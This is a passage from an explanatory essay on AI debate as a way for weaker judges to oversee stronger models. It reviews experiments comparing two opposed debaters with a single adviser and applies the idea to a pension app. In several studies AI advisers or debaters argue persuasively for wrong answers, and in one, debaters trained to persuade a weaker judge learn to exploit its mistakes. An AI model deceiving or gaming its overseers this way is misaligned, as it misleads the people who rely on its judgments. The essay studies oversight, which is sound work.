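In most successful lies, the dishonest agent passed off another digit as an 8 or a 9, for example a 5 as an 8. The researchers think this happened because the agents could reveal only pixels with ink, so the honest agent couldn't point to a blank space where an 8 would have had a line. A selector in the pension app would have the same problem if it could show records but couldn't show that one was missing. Its menu should therefore include notices written by the software, such as "This fund has no 10-year record".

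The experiment involved no people, and the judge was far simpler than a human reader. Irving and colleagues also built a website where human players argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. In informal games they found lying extremely difficult, but the players could talk as well as reveal a pixel.

### Debates with verified quotations

Later researchers tested debate with human judges and longer texts. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, asked judges hard questions about science fiction stories that the judges weren't allowed to read. Two skilled human debaters had read the story, and one defended the right answer while the other defended a wrong one. On each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation that software certified as exact. In the comparison condition, called *consultancy*,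 the judge talked to a single adviser who defended the wrong answer half the time.

Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. In 52% of the consultancy errors, the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. Requiring exact quotations doesn't prevent this. In 46% of the debate errors, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, so an opposing selector helps only if it is good at finding important arguments and evidence. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy.

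*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports better results from AI debaters on similar questions. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second copy picked the most persuasive. Software marked every quotation that matched the story exactly, and judges were to trust only those quotations. Human judges answered correctly 88% of the time with two opposed debaters, 78% with one adviser and 60% with no help.

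The researchers also varied how persuasive the AI systems were, this time with language models as the judges. Judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a lone adviser was. Lone advisers improved most at defending wrong answers, and they had no opponent to expose the errors. This suggests that a single selector could become more dangerous as models improve, while a pair of opposed selectors might become more useful.

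The debaters in both studies wrote prose as well as choosing quotations, so the results don't show what opposed selection does by itself. Khan and colleagues came closer to testing this with GPT-4-Turbo as debater and judge. Accuracy was highest when the debaters could only quote, lower when they could quote and argue, and lowest when they could only argue. The order was the same for single advisers. Prose apparently helped the side with the wrong answer more. Nobody repeated this test with human judges, but in the exam experiments by Perez and colleagues, people also did much better when they saw a sentence for every option.

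### Debate on real-world claims

People already have opinions about real questions, unlike readers of an unfamiliar story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease. GPT-4o argued from reference sources, either as two debaters or as one adviser. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% with one adviser. When the lone adviser argued for a false answer to people who had started with the right one, only 49.3% of their final answers were still right.

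Debate's advantage over a lone adviser was 15 percentage points for people with mainstream views, but under five points and not statistically significant for sceptics.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, argued about little-known developments in science and technology. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. The debate group started ten points lower, so part of its gain may be ordinary movement back towards 50%.

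| Study | Judges | Evidence available to the judges | Two debaters | One adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | Certified quotations and prose | 84% | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | Verified quotations and prose | 88% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | Verified quotations and prose | 76% | 54% |
| Rahman and colleagues | People | Prose citing sources | 70.1% | 60.0% |
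| Carro and colleagues | People | Prose | 57.6% | 48.8% |

Debate beat a single adviser by roughly ten points in all four studies with people. Overall accuracy was highest where software verified the quotations, but the questions also differed between studies, so the table can't show how much verification contributed.

Results with language models as judges are less consistent. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall wasn't statistically significant. One 2026 study that they review found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In another, training debaters to persuade a weaker model acting as judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

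A growing gap in ability could also weaken the method. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate at a given gap in skill, but success fell in every game as the stronger system improved.

### A second selector in the pension app

Suppose the saver asks whether to keep the fund. The software could fix two headings, "Reasons to keep this fund" and "Reasons to consider switching". One selector puts the one-year return of 9% under the first heading, and the other puts the benchmark's 14% under the second. The first selector then adds the five-year gain of 2%, and the second adds the three-year loss of 4%. Neither selector writes any text, and the saver sees four figures, some of which a single selector might have shown without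 the others. Because moving last was an advantage in the pixel game, the company could give the last choice to the selector whose side earns the company less money.

The second selector gives the saver more to read and adds some delay. It can also create false balance, because a selector told to argue against a sound fund will usually find one poor quarter. Irving and colleagues let their agents defend the same answer in the full version of debate. The app could similarly let the second selector choose "Nothing important to add", though auditors would have to check that it didn't choose this too often. Two copies of one model may also overlook the same record, and neither can show a figure that the database lacks.

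For routine questions, the company could run the second selector only during testing. If the selector repeatedly shows the benchmark in response to the one-year panel, staff can make the benchmark a companion of that panel. Every saver would then see the two together without a debate.
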